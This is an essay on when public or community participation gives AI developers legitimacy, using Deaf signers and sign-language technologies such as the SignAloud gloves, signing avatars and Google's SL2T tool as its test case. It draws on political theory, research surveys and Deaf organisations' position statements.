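# When participation gives an AI system legitimacy with the people it affects

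## What legitimacy means and why Deaf signers are a test case

AI developers make decisions that affect other people, such as which requests a chatbot refuses, whose recordings a translation model learns from, and when a product is good enough to release. Some developers now ask the public, or a community that the system affects, about such decisions, and later cite the exercise as a reason to accept the result. The views, preferences or decisions they collect from people outside the company are called participatory input. Whether this input gives the developer any right to decide is a separate question, and the dispute often starts when the people with the most to lose say that nobody consulted them.

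Sign languages are one place where that reply is common. In October 2026 the New Zealand Sign Language Board called for more Deaf people, Māori and non-Māori, in the development of AI that signs. Its chair, Catherine Greenwood, asked of any AI product that teaches the language, "Have Deaf people themselves been involved?" *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) also quotes the Board's statement that being visible in public is not consent to the use of one's language, image or movement for AI training. The article names no company, and nobody in it claims to have consulted anyone. Greenwood's question is still a good place to begin, because a developer could truthfully answer "yes" on very different grounds, such as one Deaf employee, a survey with five hundred replies, or an agreement with a Deaf association that had the power to refuse.

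### Believing in a decision and having the right to make it

Perceived legitimacy is the affected people's belief that a decision was made rightly and deserves acceptance. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide for those people, whether or not they accept the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) associates legitimacy as belief with the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on its subjects' faith in it. Normative legitimacy depends on whether power meets some standard of justification, and philosophers disagree about the standard.

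Suppose a hospital replaces its night-time interpreters with a signing avatar, a computer-generated figure that produces signs from text or speech. The hospital tells patients that a committee of Deaf people approved the change, and patients accept the avatar because they trust the committee. But no committee ever met, so the hospital's perceived legitimacy is based on an approval that never happened. Now suppose instead that a Deaf association examined the avatar, was free to refuse it, and agreed to a six-month trial. Patients then reject the avatar because of a false rumour that the vendor had paid the association's board. If the association's free decision is enough to give the hospital the right to run the trial, the hospital still has that right, even though hardly anyone believes it does.

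Researchers can measure whether people believe a system is legitimate, and experiments have tested what raises that belief, but no such measurement can show that the belief is correct. For the political theorist David Beetham, power is legitimate when its holder can justify it in terms of the subjects' beliefs, which requires more than their approval. The hospital with the invented committee fails this test. Its patients accepted the avatar because they thought Deaf people should have a say, but Deaf people had none. The philosopher Tommie Shelby adds that oppressed minorities often see institutions as illegitimate because they rightly perceive the social order as unjust. Distrust of a developer may therefore reflect an accurate reading of the record, and in that case better publicity would not remove it.

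Legitimacy is also a weaker standard than justice. John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Similarly, the right people can make a decision about an avatar in the right way and still get it wrong.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists who study the European Union distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. In 1999 Fritz Scharpf divided legitimacy into input, meaning citizens' participation and representation, and output, meaning how well the resulting policies solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that this division left out what happens between the two, which she called throughput. Extending Abraham Lincoln's phrase, she described input as government by and of the people, output as government for the people, and throughput as government *with* the people. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in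 *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge throughput by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Accountability is the strictest, since it requires decision-makers to give information, face discussion of it, and risk sanctions for misconduct.

For the hospital's avatar, input legitimacy depends on who had a say and whether the hospital responded to them. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the meetings took place in sign language, whether anyone published the questions and answers, and whether Deaf participants could hold the hospital accountable afterwards. Output legitimacy depends on whether a patient in pain can understand the avatar.

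Scholars often assume that input and output can make up for each other, so that good results excuse limited participation, or citizens' approval excuses poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that throughput, the fairness and openness of the process, cannot replace participation or good results, though a bad process can discredit both. A developer that runs a courteous, well-documented workshop and then releases unintelligible signing gains very little legitimacy from the workshop.

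The scheme fits a company less well than it fits the European Union. Schmidt writes that input in the EU comes largely from national politics, where elections already exist. A company has no electorate, so whoever designs its consultation also decides who counts as the public, which gives them a lot of power before the consultation begins.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The eight rungs, from the bottom, are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein called manipulation and therapy non-participation, because their real aim is to "educate" or "cure" the people who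 take part. She called informing, consultation and placation tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but cannot make anyone heed them. Citizens begin to negotiate only at partnership, and with delegated power and citizen control they hold most of the decision-making seats or run the programme.

On Arnstein's ladder, placation is the rung that can be mistaken for power. Officials put a few hand-picked residents on a board, where they can advise indefinitely while the officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is feasible. Surveys sit one rung lower, under consultation, and Arnstein criticized them sharply. Survey after survey had found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. But most of the women had answered without knowing what else was on offer, and they assumed that a small request was more likely to be granted. She argued that playgrounds might have ranked much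 lower if the women had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A bigger sample would not have fixed the problem, because the women would still not have known their options. By her measure, a survey about a chatbot's behaviour remains consultation however many people answer, unless something obliges the developer to act on the answers.

Consultation can change a plan, as one of Arnstein's own cases shows. Planners in Denver believed that residents overcharged by local shopkeepers needed consumer education. Residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, often when nobody else nearby would. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead, though the planners had no duty to listen. Tokenism in Arnstein's sense depends on what participants can insist on, so a consultation can be tokenistic even when it changes the plan, if participants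 still rely on the planners' goodwill.

Arnstein also listed the ladder's limits. Neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and real programmes might need 150 rungs. Hiring people from the affected group can happen on any rung, sometimes for their skills and sometimes to co-opt them, so a Deaf engineer on the team is weak evidence of how much power Deaf people have. The larger gap for this report is that the ladder measures how much power participants have but doesn't help decide who should participate. Arnstein's residents shared a neighbourhood that officials could identify, whereas the people an AI system affects may live in many different places.

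### Who should have a say, and how much

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all similarly must have the approval of all, and many credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl had governments in mind, but most contributors to the volume Fung and Gray introduce extend the principle to other bodies, including companies. A claim against an AI developer needs that extension. Influence can take the form of a vote, but also of standing to speak, representation by a union, or a rule that requires the decision-maker to review the effects on people who are absent.

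Dahl soon saw a problem with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A Latin American friend had suggested, half seriously, that his people should take part in United States elections because the results affected them so much. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) answers several such objections, including one from the philosopher Robert Nozick about suitors who all want to marry the same person. The choice affects every suitor, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Warren replies that the principle should cover only essential interests, those in governing and developing one's own life, and that a person's claim to a say grows with how deeply a decision affects those interests. On this reading, the person choosing a spouse has the essential interest, and the suitors' preferences cannot override it.

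Equal voting ignores differences in how deeply a decision affects people. Suppose a phone maker wants to train a model on signing videos that people have posted online. Ten million hearing customers would gain a mildly useful feature, while fifty thousand signers would lose control over recordings of their faces and their language. With one vote each, the signers would lose by two hundred to one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Stakes here are effects on how well a person's life goes, so strong feelings alone do not give someone a stake.

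They state the proposal precisely for a choice between options x and y. Let I(x) stand for how well a person's interests fare under x, and let f be a function that gives a gain more weight when the person receiving it is worse off. Each person's vote then has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, the size of the difference the choice makes to that person. If everyone votes according to their interests, the weighted majority picks whichever option has the higher total of f(I) across the population, because the weights on the two sides add up to the total gains and losses in f(I).

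Leaving f aside, if each of the phone maker's customers gains 1 unit and each signer loses 300, the signers have 15 million units of weight against the customers' 10 million, and they win. If each signer loses 100, they have only 5 million and lose, although each still has 100 times as much at stake as any customer. Proportional power protects a small group only while its total losses exceed the majority's total gains, so a large enough majority can outweigh almost any loss. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count veto rights as a form of power, and they would let a group decide alone on matters in which only that group has a stake. This seldom applies to sign-language technology, since hearing relatives, hospitals and employers have stakes in it too.

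Somebody also has to measure how much each person has at stake, and no neutral party has a way to do this. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses a proposal that avoids the measurement by giving each person the same total voting power to spread over decisions as they like. Signers could then save their votes for the decisions that affect them most, though a large enough majority could still outvote them.

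### Why ask the public about AI at all?

All this assumes that the people affected should help decide how an AI system behaves. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask what could justify that assumption. AI alignment is the work of making a system behave as it should, and they separate the technical problem of building constraints into a system from the normative problem of choosing them. This distinction matters when a developer describes its training method as participatory, because training a model on many people's ratings of its answers builds constraints in, and either experts or the public could supply those ratings.

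One kind of justification for participation is that it produces better results. People may know what is good for them better than experts do, and experts have biases. Defenders can also appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 independent voters has a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, and that chance approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Steingrüber and Baum object that real voters are rarely independent or reliably competent, that experts could hold a vote of their own, and that the theorem presupposes a correct answer to a moral question. The competence condition deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Asking a hearing public whether an avatar signs well comes close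 to that case.

The other kind of justification is about coercion, and Steingrüber and Baum find it the more promising of the non-instrumental arguments. Reasonable people disagree about values, so a developer cannot prove that its constraints are the right ones. If it imposes them on people who reject them, it may be coercing those people through the AI system, and a democratic decision might justify the constraints without such proof. A defender of this argument has to establish four claims: that a system's constraints can coerce its users at all, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that rule by experts could not prevent it.

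Each of the four is open to objection. An assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce people who can switch to another assistant or walk to a shop, so keeping several differently designed systems available might remove the problem without any vote. Experts might also justify their choice by a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral view by its plausibility and taking the option that scores best overall. The rules of the democratic procedure already contain moral assumptions that some of the people affected may reasonably reject. The principles everyone can agree on may be too general to govern a system, and anything more specific would again impose moral views on people who reject them.

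Steingrüber and Baum conclude by favouring mixtures of expert judgement and participation, with safeguards against monopoly. That seems right as far as it goes, and the case of signers makes the issues more specific. Their coercion argument is strongest where people have no alternative, as when a hospital offers a Deaf patient an avatar or nothing. The worry about who justifies the procedure is just as concrete for signers, since any small minority has reason to refuse a rule of one vote per user. The contrast between experts and affected people partly breaks down, because fluent Deaf signers are both.

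### Deaf signers

Sign languages are complete languages with their own vocabulary and grammar. Tang and Piper (2026), in *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies*, note that formal linguistic evidence for this arrived only in the 1960s, when William Stokoe showed that American Sign Language is a fully developed language. Signers also use facial expression, body movement and the space around them to carry meaning, much of it simultaneously, whereas spoken words come one after another. A system that tracks only the hands therefore misses part of the meaning, and a developer who does not sign may have no way of noticing.

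There is no universal sign language. Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025), in *Nothing about us without us*, count over 200 sign languages and report that only 78 of 193 countries recognise one in law. The number of languages depends on where one draws the borders between them, which is a political choice. Where the law doesn't recognise a language, its users have less legal basis for challenging a company that gets it wrong.

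By convention, "Deaf" refers to a cultural and linguistic identity and "deaf" to hearing status. Tang and Piper drop the distinction because scholars increasingly contest it and because access to Deaf culture can be a privilege. This matters when deciding who speaks for whom. *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95 per cent of deaf children are born to hearing families, and that many learn to sign late or never because medical practitioners often discourage parents from using a sign language. Most members of this community therefore do not learn its language at home. Some deaf people do not sign at all, and many hearing people do.

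Others have made decisions for Deaf signers before. In 1880 an international congress on deaf education in Milan voted to ban sign language from teaching, in favour of speech. Dalton-Reedy recounts that New Zealand's schools also suppressed signing, that Deaf education there accepted it in 1993, and that New Zealand Sign Language became an official language in 2006. The Milan vote damaged the people it was about, which is a problem for the view that a vote is enough to make a decision legitimate. Deaf scholars call the attitude behind such decisions audism, the notion that a person is superior because they hear or behave like someone who hears. Critics also called the signing gloves of 2016 audist.

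The worry has carried over to AI. Atwell and colleagues asked people on five continents what concerned them about sign-language technologies. The two most common answers, each given by 28 of the 42 respondents, were hearing people making money and few deaf people leading or contributing. The sample was tiny, nine respondents were hearing, and the questionnaire was in writing, so the figures are weak evidence of how common these views are. But both concerns are about who profits and who takes part, so better translation would not resolve either.

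In August 2026 Google released a free tool for its Android phones that turns American Sign Language into text. Glenn (2026) reports the restriction on its use in the headline, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*. Someone has to decide which conversations are low-stakes, and a signer, a hospital manager and a phone maker may well disagree.

Three models of participation offer different ways to settle who draws the line. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. A representative panel brings together people who resemble a population and combines their individual answers. A community veto lets an affected community stop or withdraw a system, a dataset or a use, whatever everyone else prefers.

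## What Deaf communities objected to in sign-language technology

Deaf people were objecting to sign-language technology well before it reached ordinary phones. Some objections are about whether a device works, but others are about who chose the project, who has to wear the equipment, who collects the prize and whose recordings went into the model. These other objections would remain even if the device worked perfectly, so a developer who notices only the complaints about accuracy may improve the system and not understand why people still object.

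### The SignAloud gloves

Two students at the University of Washington, Navid Azodi and Thomas Pryor, won the Lemelson-MIT Student Prize for SignAloud, a pair of motion-capture gloves. A Deaf person signed in American Sign Language (ASL) while wearing the gloves, and a hearing person heard the English output. The university's news office promoted SignAloud as a "sign language translation device" and a bridge between people who sign and people who don't. On 23 May 2016, Lance Forshay and Kristi Winter, who taught ASL at the university, and the linguist Emily Bender sent the news office an open letter.

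They objected that an institution had announced a translation device without consulting anyone who could judge the translation. They wrote that they were not criticising the students, whose technology they found interesting. Both students endorsed the letter, and Azodi added that it was not his job, as a hearing person, to determine what is accessible to Deaf people.

Their linguistic argument began with the fact that an ASL sign combines handshape, location, palm orientation, movement and facial expression, all at once. The signs LATE and NOT-YET differ only in facial expression, so gloves cannot tell them apart, however good the sensors are. Signers normally make CORRECT with two hands, but for some signs a table can replace one of the hands, and a glove does not detect it. Signers also use the face and body for grammar. Raised eyebrows, a turn of the torso or a movement of the mouth can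 negate a sentence, turn it into a question or mark a quotation. A device that matches hand movements to English words one at a time can therefore get every word right and still misinterpret the sentence.

Deaf viewers had already noticed problems in the gloves' demonstration video. Jeremy Quiroga, a Deaf artist and certified Deaf interpreter in Seattle, could not follow the video without its captions. Michael Ratzlaff, a Deaf paraeducator, thought signers would have to rearrange their ASL into English word order to make the gloves work.

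Forshay, Winter and Bender thought there was a bigger problem than this. Even if the gloves had worked as advertised, the Deaf person would have had to put them on, connect the equipment and sign, while the hearing person only listened. The gloves also did not translate the hearing person's English reply into ASL. They concluded that SignAloud was a convenience for hearing people, and they saw audism in its underlying assumption that the Deaf person is the one who must adapt when a conversation fails. The news office had not asked any Deaf people whether they wanted a one-way device for tasks such as ordering coffee, though some might.

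In the letter, the writers also objected that the inventors and the university had gained a prize and good publicity from a minority's language, while no signer took part in the work or shared the recognition. They called this cultural appropriation. That term is open to dispute, since nobody owns a language and ASL teachers spend their careers helping hearing people learn one. But the complaint doesn't depend on ownership, because the invention was publicized as benefiting Deaf people and nobody had checked with them whether it did.

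The letter writers asked the university to adopt guidelines for research and publicity about minority groups, and to help students interested in ASL find collaborators in the Deaf community. They did not ask anyone to stop the project. Most of the letter's endorsers worked in one linguistics department, so it is better evidence of what the arguments were than of how many Deaf people shared them.

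### Where an avatar is acceptable

Two years later the dispute had reached public services, and it concerned technology that produced signing instead of recognising it. In the *WFD and WASLI Statement on Use of Signing Avatars* (2018), two international bodies objected to how public authorities were deciding where to use avatars. The World Federation of the Deaf (WFD) is made up of Deaf organisations from 135 nations, and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WASLI) of 40 national associations of interpreters.

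The two bodies cautioned against replacing human signers with avatars. They were most concerned about information that is live, complex or important to deaf people's lives, such as news broadcasts and emergency or political announcements. They accepted avatars for pre-recorded customer information that does not change, such as where to check in or queue, but only if deaf people have advised on whether the signed sentences are appropriate and no live signing or interaction is needed.

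Many of their reasons were about what machines could do in 2018. Exact word-for-sign translations often don't exist. A human interpreter prepares for an assignment and thinks about the audience, which an automated system could not do, and no online dictionary yet held a full collection of signs and their variants. Like the gloves, an avatar worked in only one direction, though with an avatar the signer could watch but not answer. The statement describes accurate live interpretation by avatar as impossible "currently", so a much better avatar could change which uses the two bodies object to.

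They also wanted deaf native signers to lead work on sign languages, and they opposed formal standardisation of any sign language. Better technology would not affect these requirements in the same way. The opposition to standardisation matters for avatars because a system that always produces the same sign for a given word standardises the language, even if nobody intended it to.

WASLI's members have a financial interest in how avatars are used, because avatars might take over their work. That doesn't discredit the statement, since the WFD, whose members represent the people who use interpreters, also signed it. The word "advising" is a more serious weakness, because a railway company could listen to deaf advisers criticise an avatar and then install it anyway. Arnstein would call this tokenism.

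### What researchers built, and with whom

Desai and colleagues, five deaf or hard-of-hearing researchers, looked at the direction of the whole field rather than at particular products like the gloves and the avatars. They searched computer-science papers from January 2021 to November 2023 and kept 101 about systems that take signing as input, which excludes work on avatars.

In 64 of the 101 papers, the main reason given for the work was to remove communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. Desai and colleagues agree that such barriers are real but object to how most of these papers describe them. Many papers treat deaf and hearing people as lacking a common language, when deaf signers often read and write the same language as their hearing neighbours and only lack access to its sound. Some portray deaf people as isolated and in need of rescue by technology, although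 most deaf people already have ways of dealing with hearing society. The focus on barriers also leads nearly everyone to work on translation into speech or text, leaving few researchers to study sign languages for their own sake.

The figure of 64 comes from abstracts and introductions, where authors tend to repeat whatever justification reviewers expect, so it may exaggerate how much thought went into the choice. But that hardly weakens Desai and colleagues' argument that, even if every paper followed good practice, the field as a whole could still be working on problems most Deaf people would not have chosen. Consultation within a single project cannot change which problems the field works on.

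They also examined who appears in the data. Of 43 public datasets, 16 contain only deaf or hard-of-hearing contributors, 11 have a mixture, 3 contain only interpreters, and 12 have no information about who signed. The three interpreter-only datasets all come from existing media broadcasts, and 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing used them. Most interpreters are hearing, and they sign under time pressure while following somebody else's speech. Deaf viewers have had trouble understanding the interpreters in some of these broadcasts. A model that scores well on such data has learned to recognize interpreters' signing, and Deaf users may have to sign more like interpreters for it to recognize theirs.

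The linguistic objection to the gloves also reappeared in a new form. By this time most researchers used cameras, which can record a face. But 34 papers relied on software that estimates body positions from video. It was trained on ordinary actions and gestures, so it tracks fine handshapes poorly. One research team recommended a reduced set of tracking points that leaves out facial expression, which would again make LATE and NOT-YET indistinguishable. Half of the papers relied on glosses, which are written labels for signs. In one dataset the ASL sign for a gift and the sign for the present time have the same label, because English uses "present" for both.

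In *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation*, Lepp, Shterionov and colleagues (2025) placed 111 articles from two earlier technical reviews of sign-language translation on a scale of how much say signers had.

| Level | What signers did | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing | 83 |
| 0 | Supplied recordings or annotations | 13 |
| 1 | Supplied data and gave feedback, which researchers were free to ignore | 13 |
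| 2 | Gave views that researchers took seriously before deciding alone | 2 |
| 3 | Made most decisions jointly with researchers | 0 |
| 4 | Worked as full partners in a jointly built team | 0 |

Lepp and colleagues placed 83 articles at level −1, the lowest on their scale, which they call "denigration". In one of them, eleven hearing people learned some ASL signs from a three-hour tutorial, and the researchers then recorded them as the signers for their system. The label is harsh for most of these articles, since Lepp and colleagues judged that 79 of the 83 had no direct effect on signers. A paper that compares two translation algorithms on old data, for example, doesn't denigrate anyone in particular. The scale also assumes that the researchers are hearing, so it would be hard to apply to a Deaf-led project. But whatever the lowest level is called, no article in the sample reported that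 signers shared in the decisions.

Misconceptions about sign language may persist partly because signers are absent from research. Tang and Piper cite a recent survey of 35 machine-learning experts in which even people who had worked on sign-language processing held such misconceptions.

Desai and colleagues doubt that adding a Deaf colleague to each project would be enough. In their experience, the invitation to collaborate often comes after hearing researchers have settled the idea and built the team, and sometimes when the paper is nearly written. There are also far more projects than Deaf researchers, who may feel that they harm their community each time they decline one. Desai and colleagues want Deaf researchers to lead and hearing researchers to support them, but they warn that claims of Deaf leadership have themselves become tokenising, and that leadership may go to the Deaf people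 who already have the most power. Two of them had worked on a dataset that their review criticises.

### Terms set in advance

In 2025 several Deaf organisations and scholars published conditions for AI products that did not exist yet. The British Deaf Association (BDA, 2025) took no position for or against AI that uses British Sign Language (BSL). It expected benefits, such as many more government websites translated into BSL, and reported one deaf contributor's suggestion that AI might protect confidentiality in ways a human interpreter cannot. It demanded that everyone in the field treat signers as "primary, non-tokenistic decision-makers" in matters of their language and community.

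In much of its paper, the BDA raises questions that it thinks must be answered first: who decides when an AI translation is appropriate, who is liable when it is wrong, whose videos trained the system, whether those people agreed, and where the profits go. The BDA accepts that a community does not legally own its language, but claims a moral authority over it. It also fears that models which favour common patterns and learn mostly from English will erode regional signs and pull BSL towards English grammar.

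The BDA also says that AI signing "cannot be stopped", which is hard to reconcile with the demand to be primary decision-makers. People who expect a technology to arrive whatever they say can still bargain over the terms, but they can't make a developer accept those terms by threatening to block the technology. The BDA therefore needs somebody else to put pressure on developers, and it calls on the government to support a framework for quality and safety. Public purchasing could also put pressure on developers, and *BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025) proposed a Deaf-led approach to purchasing.

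Gallaudet University's *ASL and AI tools*, a 2025 position statement from its linguistics department, focuses on data. Julie Hochgesang and Miako Villanueva, who present it in ASL, say the internet is full of videos of beginners signing, some uploaded as class assignments, and of interpreters at news briefings. They advise developers against training on either kind of video or scraping online dictionaries. Instead, they recommend recording deaf signers from across the community and involving deaf people "from inception to implementation". They also suggest that development teams ask questions such as which uses deaf people have in mind and who on the team is a deaf signer.

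The most detailed terms are in *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025), a book commissioned by the European Union of the Deaf. It includes a 14-point ethical framework for developers and a declaration of eleven principles. Under these terms, Deaf people must be free to choose how they communicate, which requires several good options, so nobody may impose AI as a substitute for a human interpreter. Deaf professionals must lead development. Signers must give informed consent before anyone collects their data and again for any new use, and they must be able to withdraw it. Copying a person's signing style or likeness in an avatar requires separate written permission. Developers must pay signers in proportion to how long and how widely they use the data.

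Signly, a sign-language company, funded the work through a fellowship, so at least one sponsor had a commercial interest in the rules. The opinions are those of Venade and the European Union of the Deaf.

Some of these terms will be hard to meet. Venade's declaration makes consent "fully revocable", yet it requires developers to delete or anonymise data on request only where this is technically feasible. A developer can delete a video, but removing its influence on a trained model is much harder. Anonymising doesn't solve the problem either, because facial expressions are part of the grammar, so blurring a signer's face removes part of the sentence.

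The positions also conflict over whose signing systems should be trained on. Venade requires data from deaf native signers, and the Gallaudet University linguists want data from people who grew up with the language. Desai and colleagues object to this kind of rule because it leaves out the many deaf people who learned to sign late, and a system trained only on early signers may work poorly for them. More data would ease the conflict, but someone would still have to decide which signing the system treats as correct.

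These statements are also less independent of one another than they look. Hochgesang and Maartje De Meulder both co-authored the Desai review. Venade also thanks De Meulder as a contributor, and De Meulder led a workshop on AI at the World Federation of the Deaf's 2025 conference. Participants left that workshop with a checklist of questions about data ownership, community involvement, transparency and performance in real use, according to the Federation's *Addressing the challenges and opportunities presented by AI*. As one would expect in a small field, a small group of scholars has shaped much of the written record, so five documents making the same demand are not five separate pieces of evidence that Deaf people want it.

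Some of the same people are now turning their objections into standards. The Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology (2024) began as an advisory group on AI and interpreting. It wants technology to give signers functionally equivalent access. Gallaudet University reports that the coalition and a task force on AI interpreting have released a toolkit for decision-makers.

### From SignGemma to a feature on the phone

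Google announced SignGemma, a model for translating sign language into text, in May 2025. According to Slator's *Google Invites Feedback for SignGemma, a New AI Sign Language Translation Model*, it worked best from ASL into English, and Google expected to release it by the end of that year. A Google product manager encouraged developers and members of the Deaf community to build on it. At the end of the year, Wissam (2025) asked on Google's developer forum, in *SignGemma Availability*, why the model was still not listed anywhere. Another user, InfyICETS, was told in *How to get access to SignGemma?* that Google had not officially released it.

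On 12 August 2026, Google released an ASL-to-text tool for low-stakes communication, which runs on a model called SL2T (sign-language-to-text). Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) does not mention SignGemma, so it is unclear whether one model was developed from the other. Google built the tool into its own products. Pixel 11 owners could sign to the camera wherever they would normally type, or sign their side of a conversation in Live Transcribe, an app that turns speech into text. By December, Google was extending the tool to some Samsung, Motorola and other Pixel phones (Schenck, 2026, *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter to new Pixel, Samsung, and Motorola*).

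SL2T addresses much of the criticism in the 2016 letter. It tracks the face, arms and torso as well as the hands, and it translates whole sentences without using glosses. On a standard test of ASL-to-English translation, it scored 70 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches the meaning of a reference version. Google DeepMind describes this score as far above any earlier result. The company also worked on left-handed signing and on one-handed signing, since signers often hold the phone in the other hand. The model still makes errors, especially with rapid fingerspelling. In one published example, it translated a description of a bird of prey as a creature that "eats grey" and left out the bird's claws.

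Some of the burden has shifted too. A Deaf person can sign a web search for their own purposes, with no hearing person involved. Conversation now runs both ways, but the hearing person's half arrives as written English. Signers who read English comfortably gain a lot from this, while others can speak through the phone but may struggle to understand the reply.

Google also reports far more participation than the university could have reported for SignAloud. Sam Sepah, a Deaf employee, conceived the project. Deaf partners helped to collect data, and Deaf users tested the system. Google set up an advisory committee of Deaf organisations and experts from around the world, and wrote an impact report with it. On the scale that Lepp and colleagues used, this is at least level 2, and it may be higher if the committee shared in decisions. Google DeepMind writes that the communities most affected "directly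 influence" its priorities, which could be true even if Google made every final decision. *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* (Yuan, 2026) goes further and describes the feature as developed "in partnership with the Deaf community", which credits a whole community with the work of a committee, some partners and some testers.

The objections of 2025 still apply to the training data. SL2T was trained on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it ASL. In its announcement, Google did not say where all of the data came from or what the people recorded had agreed to. Two years earlier, Tanzer and Zhang had collected over 3,000 hours of captioned signing from YouTube for Google's research (*YouTube-SL-25*, 2024), and Tanzer later joined the core team behind SL2T. This doesn't show that SL2T was trained on YouTube videos, but it does make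 it fair to ask about the data's sources and the signers' consent. When people use the feature, Google discards the camera image and sends only the positions of points on the body to its servers, which protects users but not the people whose signing was used for training.

SL2T also tests the argument that training on inexpert signers produces poor results. Google DeepMind mixed languages, dialects and levels of proficiency, and in its experiments the combined model beat models trained on a single language. The comparison changed several things at once, so it can't show that beginners' signing helps, but developers can now cite a successful model whose training data included less proficient signers. If quality keeps rising, the objection that scraping lowers quality will weaken, though this doesn't affect the objection about consent.

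### What a perfect translator would leave unanswered

If a system could translate every signer perfectly in both directions, including the face, the use of space and every regional variant, the problem with LATE and NOT-YET would disappear. So would the dispute over glosses, the errors that come from learning from interpreters, and most of the WFD and WASLI's reasons for keeping avatars away from live events. The fear that AI will reduce variation in BSL would also fade, since nobody would have a reason to abandon their own variant.

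Most of the remaining objections are about power and reward. Even if translation were perfect, the signers whose videos trained the model could still be unpaid, and there might be no evidence that they had agreed. Hearing engineers would still need to explain why they chose translation over whatever Deaf people might have wanted more. It would also be harder to decide whether a public body may withdraw human interpreters from someone who prefers them, because the public body could no longer be accused of offering something worse.

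A sign-language model's reported accuracy depends partly on whose signing is used to test it. Suppose a model correctly interprets 95 per cent of sentences from people who learned to sign in early childhood and 70 per cent from everyone else. Its reported accuracy will be 90 per cent if four-fifths of the test sentences come from early signers, but 75 per cent if only a fifth do. So even the technical objections depend on Deaf people's judgement to notice errors and say how much they matter.

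### Six conditions

The record gives six conditions for judging a developer that cites participation. If the developer fails one, the people affected have a reason to reject its claim, however well the system works.

1. Who defines the problem. SignAloud's inventors started from a barrier that they, as hearing people, perceived, and so did most of the papers in the Desai review. The British Deaf Association makes a related point about the order in which products appear. Developers put English-to-BSL translation first because they assume that deaf people mainly need messages from the English-speaking majority, and the BDA calls this a political choice. A Deaf originator such as Sepah counts in Google's favour, though an employee has to persuade an employer, and the employer may only approve the ideas that suit it.

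2. When developers ask. John H. Keiser, a Gallaudet graduate of 1905, already called it lamentable that few people took the trouble to ask the deaf for their opinion. Developers now ask more often, but frequently too late, when the only open questions are about details. Asking early has a cost that falls on a small number of Deaf experts, who cannot attend the beginning of every project. A developer that wants them there should expect to pay them and sometimes to wait.

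3. Whether people can take part in their own language. A consultation in written English favours signers who are at ease in English, and they may not be the ones who most need the technology. Desai and colleagues acknowledge their own advantages in literacy and education, and Atwell and colleagues' worldwide survey used a written questionnaire. Hiring an interpreter helps, but the trouble that Deaf viewers have with interpreted broadcasts suggests that it is not always enough. The condition applies after release as well, and Venade wants complaints procedures to work in national sign languages.

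4. Who carries the burden and who gains. With the gloves, the Deaf person wore the equipment while hearing people received the prize. With a commercial model the burden can be less visible, such as unpaid advice, or the effort of signing in a way the machine understands. The BDA suggests that companies might pay a share of their turnover towards documenting BSL or teaching hearing families to sign. That would return some of the gain to the community even where nobody can work out what each recording was worth.

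5. Who consents to the use of data. A signer who posts a video wants people to watch it, and training a commercial model is a different use. The agreement of a Deaf advisory committee cannot replace the consent of the people in the recordings, because the committee does not own their faces. Individual consent has a gap in the other direction. Each signer can agree to the use of their own video, and the resulting system may still change a language that belongs to others too.

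6. Whether refusal is possible. Tang and Piper mention a prominent online deaf community that for years has banned all posts proposing technology to "help" deaf people. Its members can refuse to listen to inventors, but they cannot stop a hospital from buying what the inventors make. A signer who dislikes Google's feature can go back to typing, but a patient whose hospital has ended its contract with interpreters has no such alternative, even if the consent form has a box for "no".

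## Who can speak for a signing community

A signer can refuse to let a company use her own videos, but she can't answer for anyone else. A developer who wants to know whether a signing community accepts a product needs an answer from someone who can speak for that community. That could be a national association, Deaf researchers, the company's own Deaf staff and advisers, ordinary signers, or hearing interpreters. Each has some authority but tends to leave somebody out.

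### Representatives who are like the people they represent

Descriptive representation means having representatives who share some relevant feature with you, such as your language, sex or race. A Deaf person on an advisory board represents other Deaf people in this sense even if none of them voted for her. Acting in their interests is different, and a hearing lawyer might do it very well.

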